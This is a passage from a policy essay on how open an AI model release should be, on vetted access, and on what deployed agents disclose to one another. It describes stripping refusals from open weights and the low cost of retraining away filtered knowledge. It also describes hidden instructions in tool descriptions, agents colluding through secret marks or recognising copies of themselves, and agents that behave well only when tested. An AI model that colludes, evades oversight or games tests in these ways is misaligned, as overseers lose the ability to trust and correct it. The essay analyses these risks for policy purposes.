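| Amazon | Whether its model gave material help beyond public research and existing tools |

Interchangeable models are a problem for tests like Meta's. If two models can each enable the same attack, both might pass because neither uniquely enables it.

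OpenAI and Anthropic argued that strict safeguards achieve little if a rival offers the same ability with weaker ones. Whether this is right depends mostly on whether dangerous users switch to the rival. Suppose two companies together serve 95% of users and block 99% of harmful requests, while a newcomer serves 5% and blocks half. If misusers are split between the companies in the same proportions as other users, 3.45% of harmful requests get through. If the two large companies then relax their filters to block only 60%, 40.5% get through, nearly twelve times as many, although both still block a larger share than the newcomer. If every misuser had already moved to the newcomer, relaxing the filters would make no difference.

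Determined criminals probably do switch to a model with weaker safeguards, but many careless or impulsive people don't. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for a dangerous one. Williams and colleagues therefore expect such accidents to increase with the number of people who use weakly protected models. They also doubt that a company can judge a rival's safeguards from outside, since it has trouble measuring its own.

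OpenAI's framework included a promise to remain more protective than the other developer. This limits how much OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, but still allows a large reduction if the other developer's safeguards are weak. European transport regulation uses a stricter comparison, known by its French abbreviation GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art, not just safer than the worst system in use.

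## Choosing how open a release should be

A model's safeguards protect people only while they stay in place, which depends largely on how open the release is. The benefits and harms of openness begin at different levels of access, though the debate often treats them as arriving together. Most of the benefits, and one of the harms, begin well before anyone can download the weights. A developer that knows the least access each benefit and harm requires can look for a level that gives a benefit without the harm.

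### Where each benefit and harm begins

Outsiders can test N's behaviour through an API. They have to examine its weights to find out why it behaves as it does, but they don't need their own copy. *Beyond the Binary* suggests sandboxes, where researchers can experiment on a model without obtaining the raw weights. A developer could also let them observe the model's internal workings there.

A company that wants to sell an invoicing product built on N also needs only an API. But if customers want several hosting companies to compete on price, those companies need the weights. A clinic that isn't allowed to send patient records off its premises needs them too. A firm that wants its own agent to work with N needs only a description of the messages N sends and accepts, and perhaps a test server that imitates N.

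N can cause one of the four harms, supplying the missing part of a combination, as soon as the public has any access to it. The invoice fraudster needed only N's ordinary answers. The other three harms begin once people can download N, permanently remove its refusals and use it unobserved.

People who download a model can run agents that no provider can switch off. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* points out that nearly all research on keeping AI systems under control assumes an operator who wants to stay in control and takes basic precautions. Someone who builds an agent at home from a downloaded model may not take any.

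| Least access | Benefit that begins here | Harm that begins here | Benefit without the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published interface specification | Other companies build agents that work with N | None | Yes |
| App or API for the public | Outsiders test N's behaviour and build competing products on it | N supplies the missing part of a combination | Not for combinations; yes for the other three harms |
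| API with fewer refusals, for vetted defenders | Defence, for those who already have access | Misuse by a dishonest member or through a stolen account | Mostly |
| Supervised work on the weights | Researchers study how N works inside | None, unless the weights leak | Yes |
| Download for vetted organisations | Local use by those organisations | Removed safeguards, unmonitored use and uncontrolled agents, among those organisations | Only until a copy leaks |
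| Open weights | Local use, defence and research without permission; competition between any hosts | The same three harms, among everyone | No |

Few of the benefits require public weights. Those that do are mostly benefits for people who can't get permission or can't wait for it.

### The July letter and the Hugging Face defence

On 24 July 2026, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. The trade news site PPC Land later reported 77, and by 3 August the number had passed 270.

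The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, give customers control over their data, and create competition among chip-makers, hosts and application companies. They concede that nobody can recall published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they say that defenders need models comparable to attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure that could go wrong in ways outsiders can't detect.

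Many of the signatories would profit from more open models, since they sell the chips or rent out the servers that run them. But Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI also signed, and both still depend on selling access to closed models. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

A recent incident illustrates the signatories' argument about defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team wanted to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of real attack commands. The team then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and did in hours what would usually have taken days.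 "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026).

Hugging Face got two benefits from the open model, but only one of them required a local copy. It needed a model that would examine attack code, which a closed model could also have done if the provider had approved the team beforehand. The local copy also let it keep the attackers' data and the stolen credentials on its own machines. The company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

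The example gives less support to the claim that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with reduced refusals for the test. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse the logs, although it was weaker and in AISI's tests had only matched closed models four to seven months older. Finding a flaw before an attacker does is harder than analysing logs and may well require a model as strong as the attacker's.

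Nor would a ban on open weights have prevented this attack, because the models that carried it out were closed.

### The ten-minute test and Amodei's reply

Two months before the letter, the Financial Times and the safety group Alice tested altered versions of open models, as reported in the Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The Financial Times used a publicly available tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without special hardware. The altered model answered questions on dangerous subjects that the original had refused. The tool's creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 such models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

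Google replied that this was a known problem for all open models and that it evaluated its own before launch. The test shows that removing refusals no longer takes a skilled team, though it didn't measure whether the answers would help a criminal more than a search engine would. The download figures come from the tool's creator, and many of those users may have wanted a model that would write violent fiction. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a common label for models without refusals. A developer that publishes N's weights should assume that a version without refusals will be available the same day.

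Three days after the letter, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied that the company wanted to ban open models to protect its business, as some people had claimed, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought that forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, since the criminals misusing them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

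He wants mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend). The tests would cover all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release and exempt weaker ones. He writes that the tests would have to be global and include China to be effective.

Amodei disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The balance may be different in computer security, because a company can often repair a flaw within days of finding it. A single rule on openness for all kinds of danger would probably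 be wrong for some of them.

The same tests can cover open and closed models, as long as testers switch off an open model's safeguards first. The limit on acceptable harm can then be the same for both.

The two sides agree on more than their public dispute suggests, since the signatories also support evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They differ more on what to do when the evidence is uncertain. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That can work for a closed model, because the provider can respond to the first case, but an open-weight model can't be withdrawn by then. Amodei is right that the evidence has to come from tests before release. But a test shows what a model can do, not how much harm will follow, so a regulator shouldn't block a release over a high score alone. It should ask for a written scenario in which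 the tested capability leads to harm that other available systems wouldn't already cause.

### Safeguards that survive a download

The choice would be easier if developers could build safeguards that users couldn't remove. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviews the options and concludes that none offers a hard guarantee. Users can undo current tamper-resistant training in minutes with dozens of examples. They can also switch off a filter that comes with the model, although such filters still help prevent accidents and misuse by unskilled users.

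AISI's researchers consider two measures especially important. One is an audit in which testers get the full weights and try to retrain the model to cause harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The other is removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the second measure by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. For the strictest filter, they discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list linked to hazardous biology, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models knew much less about these topics than unfiltered models and did as well on others. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on hazardous text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

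However, the filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge provided alongside the question, for example by a search tool. None of the defences the researchers tried held up when the model was both retrained and given this knowledge. Another AI model could provide it as easily as a search tool. So if N's developer filters N's training data, it should test N with a second model that can supply what was filtered out.

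The computing for ten thousand steps is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost less than $100. The researchers ran a similar experiment with models that learn patterns in proteins instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left them about as good at everything else. The effect was greater in larger models. Retraining the models on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost $47 to $79 in computing time.

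These prices assume that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to retrain a model. They also rise with model size, as a model 4.6 times larger needed roughly three to six times as much computation to restore. If the cost grew in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which would deter a curious teenager but not an organised criminal group. The dollar figure is a guess far beyond the data, and language models may behave differently.

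Filtering is still worth doing for an open release, particularly when the danger comes from specialised knowledge and the data is hard to get. It can't do much about the invoice fraud, because the fraud relies on polite letters about payments, which honest customers also want N to write.

### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* accepts that safeguards are unreliable and instead proposes controlling who can get a model. Most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a defined safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share data only with approved users. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox. The paper also accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

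One objection is that vetted downloads leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of an early Llama model to selected researchers, and within a week somebody had posted them publicly. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient has a 1% chance per year of losing a copy, independently of the others. With 20 recipients, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18%. With 200 recipients it is 87%:

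1 − 0.99^200 = 0.87

If a vetted download programme were large enough to serve most researchers, the model would probably leak, which would make it an open release in effect. A sandbox scales better because researchers never receive a copy of the model, but it costs more to run and doesn't let them work on their own machines. A developer should offer vetted downloads only for models whose leak it could tolerate.

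Another objection is that one company's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equally capable model. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* makes this point about uncontrolled agents and doubts that governments could agree on a remedy in time. Worldwide restrictions would need the cooperation of at least the United States, the EU, China and Russia, and perhaps severe penalties and intrusive surveillance, which the essay does not recommend. This is a good reason not to count on tiers as a permanent barrier, but they can still delay a dangerous capability until the next developer catches up, which gives software companies months to repair flaws.

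The most basic objection is to the presumption in favour of caution. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that if open models always stay behind closed ones, everyone will have to rent the best AI from a few large firms. Crossing a threshold also suddenly exposes developers of open models to duties and possible liability that they can't easily meet once they no longer control the model. The essay therefore argues that anyone who wants to restrict open models should first show, with a minimum level of confidence, that the risk is unacceptable and that cheaper measures won't work. Such measures include banks blocking suspicious payments and laboratories checking who orders dangerous materials.

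The essay, written in August 2025, rests partly on the claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim is hard to maintain for cyberattacks after OpenAI's models found and used previously unknown flaws in July 2026, but those events do not weaken the worry about dependence. The essay also accepts that governments could, if necessary, require an outside evaluation before release and a documented decision. *Beyond the Binary* recommends much the same, so the remaining dispute is over what should happen when the evaluation is inconclusive. A short delay for more testing seems reasonable before an irreversible step, provided the rule specifies when the delay ends.

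### Who vetted access leaves out

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved defenders more use of its models' security skills. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face after the attack and invited other defenders to apply. Approval then could help Hugging Face make repairs and respond to future attacks, but its team had needed a model during the first investigation. The attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend, when an application might well have waited until Monday for review.

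Vetted access can suit a large security team that applies early, but it suits a small hospital much less if its only IT technician has never heard of the programme. It may also exclude people in countries the provider doesn't serve, independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them, and critics the provider would rather not help. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that open models remain important for sensitive data, regulated work and authorised security testing, and that restrictions may favour large AI companies.

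Even approved users can lose access. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after reports of a jailbreak. A hospital with its own copy of a model doesn't depend on such decisions.

Some organisations can't use open weights either, because they lack the hardware or skills to run them. Hugging Face had both and could run GLM-5.2 on short notice. One reader of its disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for companies with less equipment. That is a fair question for most of the organisations that attackers target.

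A rule could reduce these gaps without requiring open weights by making developers of restricted models decide ordinary applications for access within, say, two weeks and emergency ones within an hour, including at weekends. A public body such as a national cybersecurity centre could vet applicants, so that companies don't choose their own critics, and could run a model for organisations that can't run one themselves. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and for many defenders an older open model will be enough.

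### Opening some parts and not others

A developer can publish several things without publishing N's weights. The easiest is the interface specification, which lets other companies build agents that can exchange invoices with N and gives an attacker little information he couldn't get by sending N a few messages.

Test results need more care. If N's developer publishes the success rate of N with F and W, other developers can check it and avoid repeating the work. But also publishing how to divide the task would give the fraudster instructions. The developer could publish the scenario, the success rates and the number of runs, and give the exact prompts only to other testers and the regulator.

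Developers may also be able to withhold part of the model itself. Maiwald and colleagues describe training methods that concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small subset of a model's parameters. The developer can then remove those parameters from the public version and keep the full version for trusted users. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on a similar "modular" approach. If this works at scale, a university could download a model with knowledge of ordinary biology while a vetted vaccine laboratory uses the complete one. The developer would still have to test how easily someone could retrain the public version to recover the removed knowledge.

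A simpler option is to publish the weights of a smaller or older model and keep the strongest one closed. OpenAI did this in 2025, when it released gpt-oss two days before its stronger closed model GPT-5.

### N at two levels of capability

Suppose N's developer has two candidates for release. The weaker N writes competent business letters but loses track of long correspondences. The stronger N can deal with dozens of suspicious bookkeepers at once, as in the original case. The developer tests each with F and W, first behind an API that monitors whole accounts, then as a download with the refusals removed. The table shows illustrative numbers of successful frauds per 100 attempts.

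| | Without N | N behind a monitored API | N as open weights | Added by opening the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker N | 12 | 13 | 14 | 1 |
| Stronger N | 12 | 25 | 46 | 21 |

(The stronger N reached 40 in the earlier test. Here, monitoring whole accounts reduces that to 25.)

The developer should publish the weights of the weaker N. Publishing them adds about one success per 100 attempts, but it lets clinics run the model on their own premises and researchers study how it works inside. Before publishing, the developer should let auditors try to retrain the model for worse purposes, and should check how its agents behave with no provider to stop them. It should also do enough runs, because the margin of error on that one-point difference is more than 5 points either way with 300 runs of each kind, and less than 1.5 with 5,000.

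The stronger N should stay behind the API. Releasing it openly would nearly double successful frauds compared with the monitored version, and the developer could never undo the release. Vetted researchers can study it in a sandbox, and other companies can build compatible agents from its specification. Even the API release adds 13 successful frauds per 100 attempts, which the developer has to justify separately.

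This answer could change if another developer publishes an open model as good as the stronger N. The first column might then rise from 12 to 44, and opening N would add only 2. Publication would be much easier to defend, unless the total had already passed the ceiling above which even small additions are unacceptable. Better defences at banks could also make publication easier to defend, by making each success less costly.

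More severe harm would call for a less open release. Suppose even the weaker N could help someone attack a hospital's network. An added success rate of one in 100 might then be too much to accept permanently, and N's weights should stay private too.

Poor monitoring of the API is a bad reason to open the stronger N, though. If monitoring achieved nothing, opening the weights would add only 6 successes to the 40 the API version would already allow. But those 40 are a reason to improve the monitoring or narrow access to the API, and the developer can do that only while the weights are private.

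The clinic that can't send its records to an API couldn't use the stronger N. It could download the weaker one, which is probably good enough for appointment letters.

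## What deployed agents should reveal to one another

A rule on whether a model's weights are public doesn't determine what deployed agents disclose to each other. Suppose a clinic downloads an open-weight model, N, and lets it book blood tests. Anyone can study N's weights, but the laboratory's agent that receives a booking can't tell which model wrote it or who is running that model. N's developer could instead keep the weights private and let every agent that N contacts check which firm N acts for and what N may sign.

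### What programs gain by reading each other

Game theorists have studied the extreme case, in which each player can read the other's entire decision procedure. Their usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

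Whatever B does, A earns more by defecting, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1, although they could have had 3.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let the players submit computer programs that can read each other. His program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and earn 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a stable pair a program equilibrium.

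A program that other agents can read can still be exploited. If it always cooperates, an opponent that reads it will defect and get a payoff of 5, leaving the program with 0. Tennenholtz's program is safe from this because it decides whether to cooperate based on what it reads in the opponent's code.

The deal may also be unfair. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome of the players' strategies that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against hostile opponents, which is 1 in this game. Suppose A's program cooperates half the time and B's always cooperates, as long as neither player switches programs. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B would prefer 3, but it has no reason to switch because it would then get at most 1.

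Having programs compare each other's source code is fragile, since one extra space makes two otherwise identical programs defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that instead look for proofs about each other's behaviour. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches all proofs up to a set length and cooperates only if it finds one showing that its opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it.

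Two copies of DUPOC cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each waits for proof that the other will cooperate. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and academics what the copies would do, around 95% guessed that they would defect. The copies cooperate because of a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that concern their own provability. Roughly, one can write a sentence that means "if the agents verify this sentence, they will both cooperate". Verifying it would make them cooperate, so the sentence is true, and the agents can verify it by following this same argument.

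Two copies of CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") both defect, even though the rule gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt, because each finds a proof of defection by a circular route. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved for one specific proof system that DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates. An agent that others can read may therefore do better by asking for evidence than by trusting by default. DUPOC also gives honest agents a reason to be easy to check, since it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled for it to analyse.

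### Experiments with language models

Language models can read an opponent's strategy from its code without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they had scrambled every name in the code.

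The researchers then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other, with the payoffs in the table above. The agents played ten games of ten rounds each, and after each game they could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive when it helped.

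The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents, and the honest ones lost only moderately to them. In a simulation where successful types became more common, a population of honest agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where agents collected coins on a grid, those that simply maximised their score displaced both other types.

These results don't show how much the readable code contributed to cooperation, because players in a repeated game can also sustain it by punishing a defection in the next round. The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards, when the agents could adapt to what they had already seen.

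*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested strategies written in plain language. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with the other or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Nine strategies played each other and themselves in both roles. The winner, with 59.1 points, shared only with strategies that would share with it. Always sharing earned 48.1 points, and always taking came last with 40.4. Two other models made the same decision as Claude in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases.

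Under this scoring, a player gained about five times as much when another player shared with it as it lost by sharing. A cooperative strategy could therefore lose a lot if others misread it as selfish, and nearly all the disagreements between the models were about such borderline cases.

The tournament was small. Unlike in real markets, players could not publish one strategy and follow another, because the language model always applied the published one.

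### Why the theory transfers poorly to neural networks

Publishing N's weights wouldn't give other agents the same assurance, because nobody can tell by reading billions of numbers whether N will pay a particular invoice. N's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and what other agents write to it. Even ordinary code is hard to judge when an opponent wrote it. Glass describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random.

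A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues shows that disclosure does not change a game's stable outcomes if each player can make its program behave in any way without changing what the other sees. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both players still defect. If both were cooperating, either could secretly switch to defection and get 5 instead of 3, because the other would see no change and keep cooperating.

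Test results have the same weakness. An agent could behave well on every test input and differently elsewhere, so a partner can rely on the results only if the agent can't tell a test from a real deal.

Open weights make such a switch easy. The owner of an agent built on W can truthfully name the model one day, retrain it the next, and keep making the same claim. Someone with a downloaded copy of W can check it against the original file's digital fingerprint, but another company's agent sees only messages. A hosting company that both sides trust could confirm which file it runs, though it would also have to confirm the agent's instructions and tools.

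More of the theory carries over if developers put important promises in ordinary code outside the model. For example, a short program could block N's payments until the warehouse confirms delivery, whatever N writes. If a bank or marketplace runs that program, neither N's owner nor the supplier can secretly replace it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner see a similar advantage in agents that act through submitted code, which people can inspect and test, though neither researcher tried to prove any of the code safe.

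### What each disclosure gives away

A useful partner and a skilled opponent may receive the same information. The table shows what each could do with six facts about N.

| Disclosure | What it makes possible | What an opponent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Recognising N again and checking its record | A way to follow N from deal to deal |
| Responsible party | Complaints, refunds and legal claims | The customer's name, which may reveal how much it can pay |
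| Permissions | Avoiding deals that N has no authority to make | The largest sum it can request without a person noticing |
| Model version | Tracing faults and finding agents that may fail together | A choice of attacks known to work on that model |
| Test results | Deciding how much to trust N with | A list of N's weaknesses |
| Decision rule | Cooperation that depends on the other side's conduct | N's lowest acceptable offer, or a way round its checks |

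An agent's model version can be valuable to an attacker. In the Magentic Marketplace experiment, hidden instructions worked on some models and not on others, so a dishonest seller that knew which model it faced could target only the vulnerable ones.

Before publishing a decision rule, the developer should ask what an opponent would do after reading it. If N's rule is to accept any payment plan of up to 60 days, every debtor will ask for 60 days. If the rule is to release goods only after the money arrives, the debtor's best response is to pay. Like DUPOC, the second rule is safe to publish because knowing it gives the other side no way to profit from cheating.

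### Agent identifiers and the systems behind them

An agent identifier is a verifiable label that identifies an agent and whoever is responsible for it. A name in a message is not enough, because anyone can type it. One workable design uses digital signatures.

An issuer checks that the supplier is a real company and that the company has authorised the agent. It then signs a certificate that links the company and the agent to a public key, which is a number that others use to check the agent's signatures. The agent keeps the matching private key secret. When the agent contacts N, N sends it a random number to sign. N checks the signature and the certificate, then asks the issuer whether the certificate is still valid. An impostor couldn't reuse an old reply, because N sends a new number each time.

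Certificates for agents require shared services such as issuers, lists of cancelled certificates and somewhere to report abuse. Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, and colleagues use the term "agent infrastructure" for shared systems and protocols that exist outside agents and shape how they interact. Its functions include linking actions to the people responsible, setting the terms on which agents interact, and detecting and repairing harm. A certificate helps identify who is responsible, but someone still has to investigate a complaint and stop the agent.

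No developer can build all of this into a model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) treats rules for delegating to agents and for interactions between them as a separate layer of governance that complements rules for models.

Identifiers could help against the invoice fraud, because the fraudster pretends to be a supplier the victim already knows. How much they help depends on how many honest suppliers use them. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of invoices are false and that fraudsters obtain a valid identifier for 5% of those, for example by stealing a key. If 10% of honest invoices carry an identifier, about 2.1% of invoices without one are false, so N learns almost nothing from a missing identifier. If 95% of honest invoices carry one, about 28% of those without it are false, and N has good reason to ask a person to check them. The EU Code doesn't require identifiers,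 and whether a rule should do so is a policy choice.

A valid identifier doesn't prove that its holder is honest. A fraudster can register a real company whose name differs by one letter from the supplier's, and the issuer will correctly certify it. N should therefore compare the whole identifier with the one on file and have a person confirm any change of identifier or bank account through a separate channel. If a thief steals the supplier's private key, the thief will pass even that comparison until the issuer cancels the certificate.

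Identifiers can also expose honest users. If someone's personal agent uses the same identifier to compare washing machines, book a doctor and look for a divorce lawyer, the companies can combine their records. The agent could instead use a different identifier with each company, while the issuer keeps the link to its owner and reveals it only under a defined legal process. The issuer then holds a sensitive record, so it should store as little as possible about whom the agent contacts. It should also be able to cancel all of an abuser's identifiers together, so that the abuser can't escape a bad record by switching identifiers.

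### What the two main protocols cover

Agents also need a common format for their messages. *Agents of Change* (Krejsa and von Davier, 2025) describes two protocols that leading companies support. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), announced in late 2024, connects AI systems to data and business tools. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) helps agents from different developers hand tasks to each other. N might use MCP to look up a delivery record and A2A to ask the supplier's agent for a corrected invoice.

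Through MCP, N receives a list of available tools and a description of each. Under A2A, an agent publishes a card listing its name, provider, skills and accepted login methods. Both protocols can use standard web security to check that a request comes from someone with access to a particular account, or that a reply comes from a particular web address.

N needs much more assurance than these checks provide before it pays. They don't establish that a tool works as described, that an agent has authority to sign a contract, or that it runs the model its owner claims. A dishonest supplier could even use a description to attack N by hiding an instruction in it. N should treat the descriptions as claims by the other party, like text in an invoice.

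### When recognition helps agents collude

Disclosure that helps two agents keep a fair bargain can also help them cheat someone else. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much eight simple programs knew about each other in a prisoner's dilemma, using mutual cooperation to represent collusion. More information generally produced more cooperation, except in some narrow ranges where the programs knew little. The effect may be much larger or smaller for language models than for these formal programs, but GPT-4 agents have already kept prices high without exchanging messages.

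Tennenholtz's program shows how recognition could make this easier. Two sellers' agents could each keep prices high when the other carries a particular mark and undercut any seller without it. The mark could be an odd phrase in a product description that means nothing to customers. The rules of Glass's tournament prohibited such secret handshakes, but a real marketplace would have to detect them before it could stop them.

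A marketplace can limit this by controlling what each party can see. A seller's agent can prove its identity to customers and the operator without showing competitors its model version or pricing rule. The operator can also replace free text between competitors with fixed forms, which leave less room for a hidden mark. It can keep the messages for an auditor.

The same applies when one agent checks another's work. If a second copy of N reviews N's payments, neither should learn that the other is a copy, and the reviewer should receive the payment records without any messages from the agent it is checking. This removes the easiest way to collude, but it won't prevent all collusion, since the copies may recognise each other's style.

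### A disclosure list for N

The list below assumes that N handles invoices for small firms and that its developer hosts it.

| What N discloses | Who receives it | How the recipient can check it |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI agent, with its identifier | Everyone it contacts | Signature and the issuer's list of cancelled certificates |
| The firm that answers for it | Every business it deals with | The issuer's check of the company register |
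| A contact who can stop it | Everyone it contacts | The issuer tests the contact regularly |
| Authority for a particular deal | The other party, after a binding offer | Signed confirmation from the firm's payment system |
| Fixed commitments, such as payment after delivery | Every trading partner | A bank or marketplace runs the code that enforces them |
| Model version, instructions and tools | The marketplace operator and incident investigators | The host's signed records |
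| Test results | A summary for customers and marketplaces; details for the regulator and approved testers | An outside tester's signed report |
| Payment limits and negotiating strategy | Nobody outside the firm | No check needed |

A buyer's agent should confirm that it is authorized to pay a price only after the supplier has made a binding offer at that price. Otherwise, the supplier's agent could find the buyer's payment limit by asking about different prices. If the limit is a whole number of euros between 1 and 1,000, ten yes-or-no questions are enough. Binding offers make this search riskier because the buyer could accept any of them, and the supplier would then have to sell at that price.

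If an agent doesn't disclose its model version, its trading partners will find it harder to avoid depending on the same model as everyone else. The marketplace operator can instead monitor how many agents share a model and warn participants when too many do, without naming the model each one uses. Investigators need the exact version and instructions after an incident, so the host should record both for every deal.

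If the developer publishes N's weights, it can't make other people's copies follow this list, and it shouldn't certify copies it doesn't run. A firm that runs its own copy would need its own identifier and would be responsible for what that copy does. If a copy without an identifier places an order, the supplier's agent could still accept it but should ask for payment in advance.

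## Reviewing a release when other systems appear

Every decision about N so far, from its access level to what it discloses, depends on which other systems are available at the time. The same was true of F. When F was released, the best model a fraudster could pair with it was W, and the two succeeded in 12 of 100 attempts. After N's release, the three models together succeed in 40 of 100. F's weights and filters haven't changed, but the reasoning behind its release no longer holds.

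A new model can quickly make a developer's assumptions about other systems outdated. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that the model matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws in tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep. Any developer who had assumed that attackers couldn't download such a model had to reconsider.

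### What the EU Code requires after release

Under Measure 7.2 of the EU Code, the Model Report that a signatory gives the AI Office must explain why the model's risks are acceptable. It must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

Measure 7.6 requires an updated report when the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Samwald and colleagues give these examples of such grounds:

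- One of the conditions described in the report has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially.
- People use the model, or build it into systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

The signatory must base the update on a full risk assessment, though it can reuse the parts that are still valid. If it changes the model itself, it must finish the assessment before releasing the changed version. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem.

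Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. This exemption makes sense if the danger comes from the model alone, but it can let signatories skip the routine check when only the model's surroundings have changed.

Measure 1.3 also requires the signatory to review its whole risk framework every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if, for example, safeguards are likely to become materially less effective. If any of this work shows that a risk is, or soon will be, unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

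### Whether a rival's release counts

None of the examples in Measure 7.6 mentions another company's release. An incident with a "similar model" counts, but the Code defines similar models as those with materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. That definition covers a rival that does the same things as F, but not a better version of W, which is dangerous because it does what F refuses to do.

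The example about inaccurate assessments is broad enough to cover a rival's release, though F's developer could reply that its assessment was accurate at the time. It would be clearer to list such a release in the Model Report as a condition that would undermine the decision. Open models have followed closed ones so quickly that F's developer could hardly call the release unforeseeable. The AI Office could settle the question by asking every signatory which skills it assumes other available models lack.

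A review also depends on somebody noticing the other system's release. The Code's monitoring duty in Measure 3.5 concerns the signatory's own model. Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests at "trigger points", which the signatory may define by time, user access or computing power, among other things. A signatory could make other companies' releases trigger points, but the Code doesn't require it to.

### Who reports an incident that involves several models

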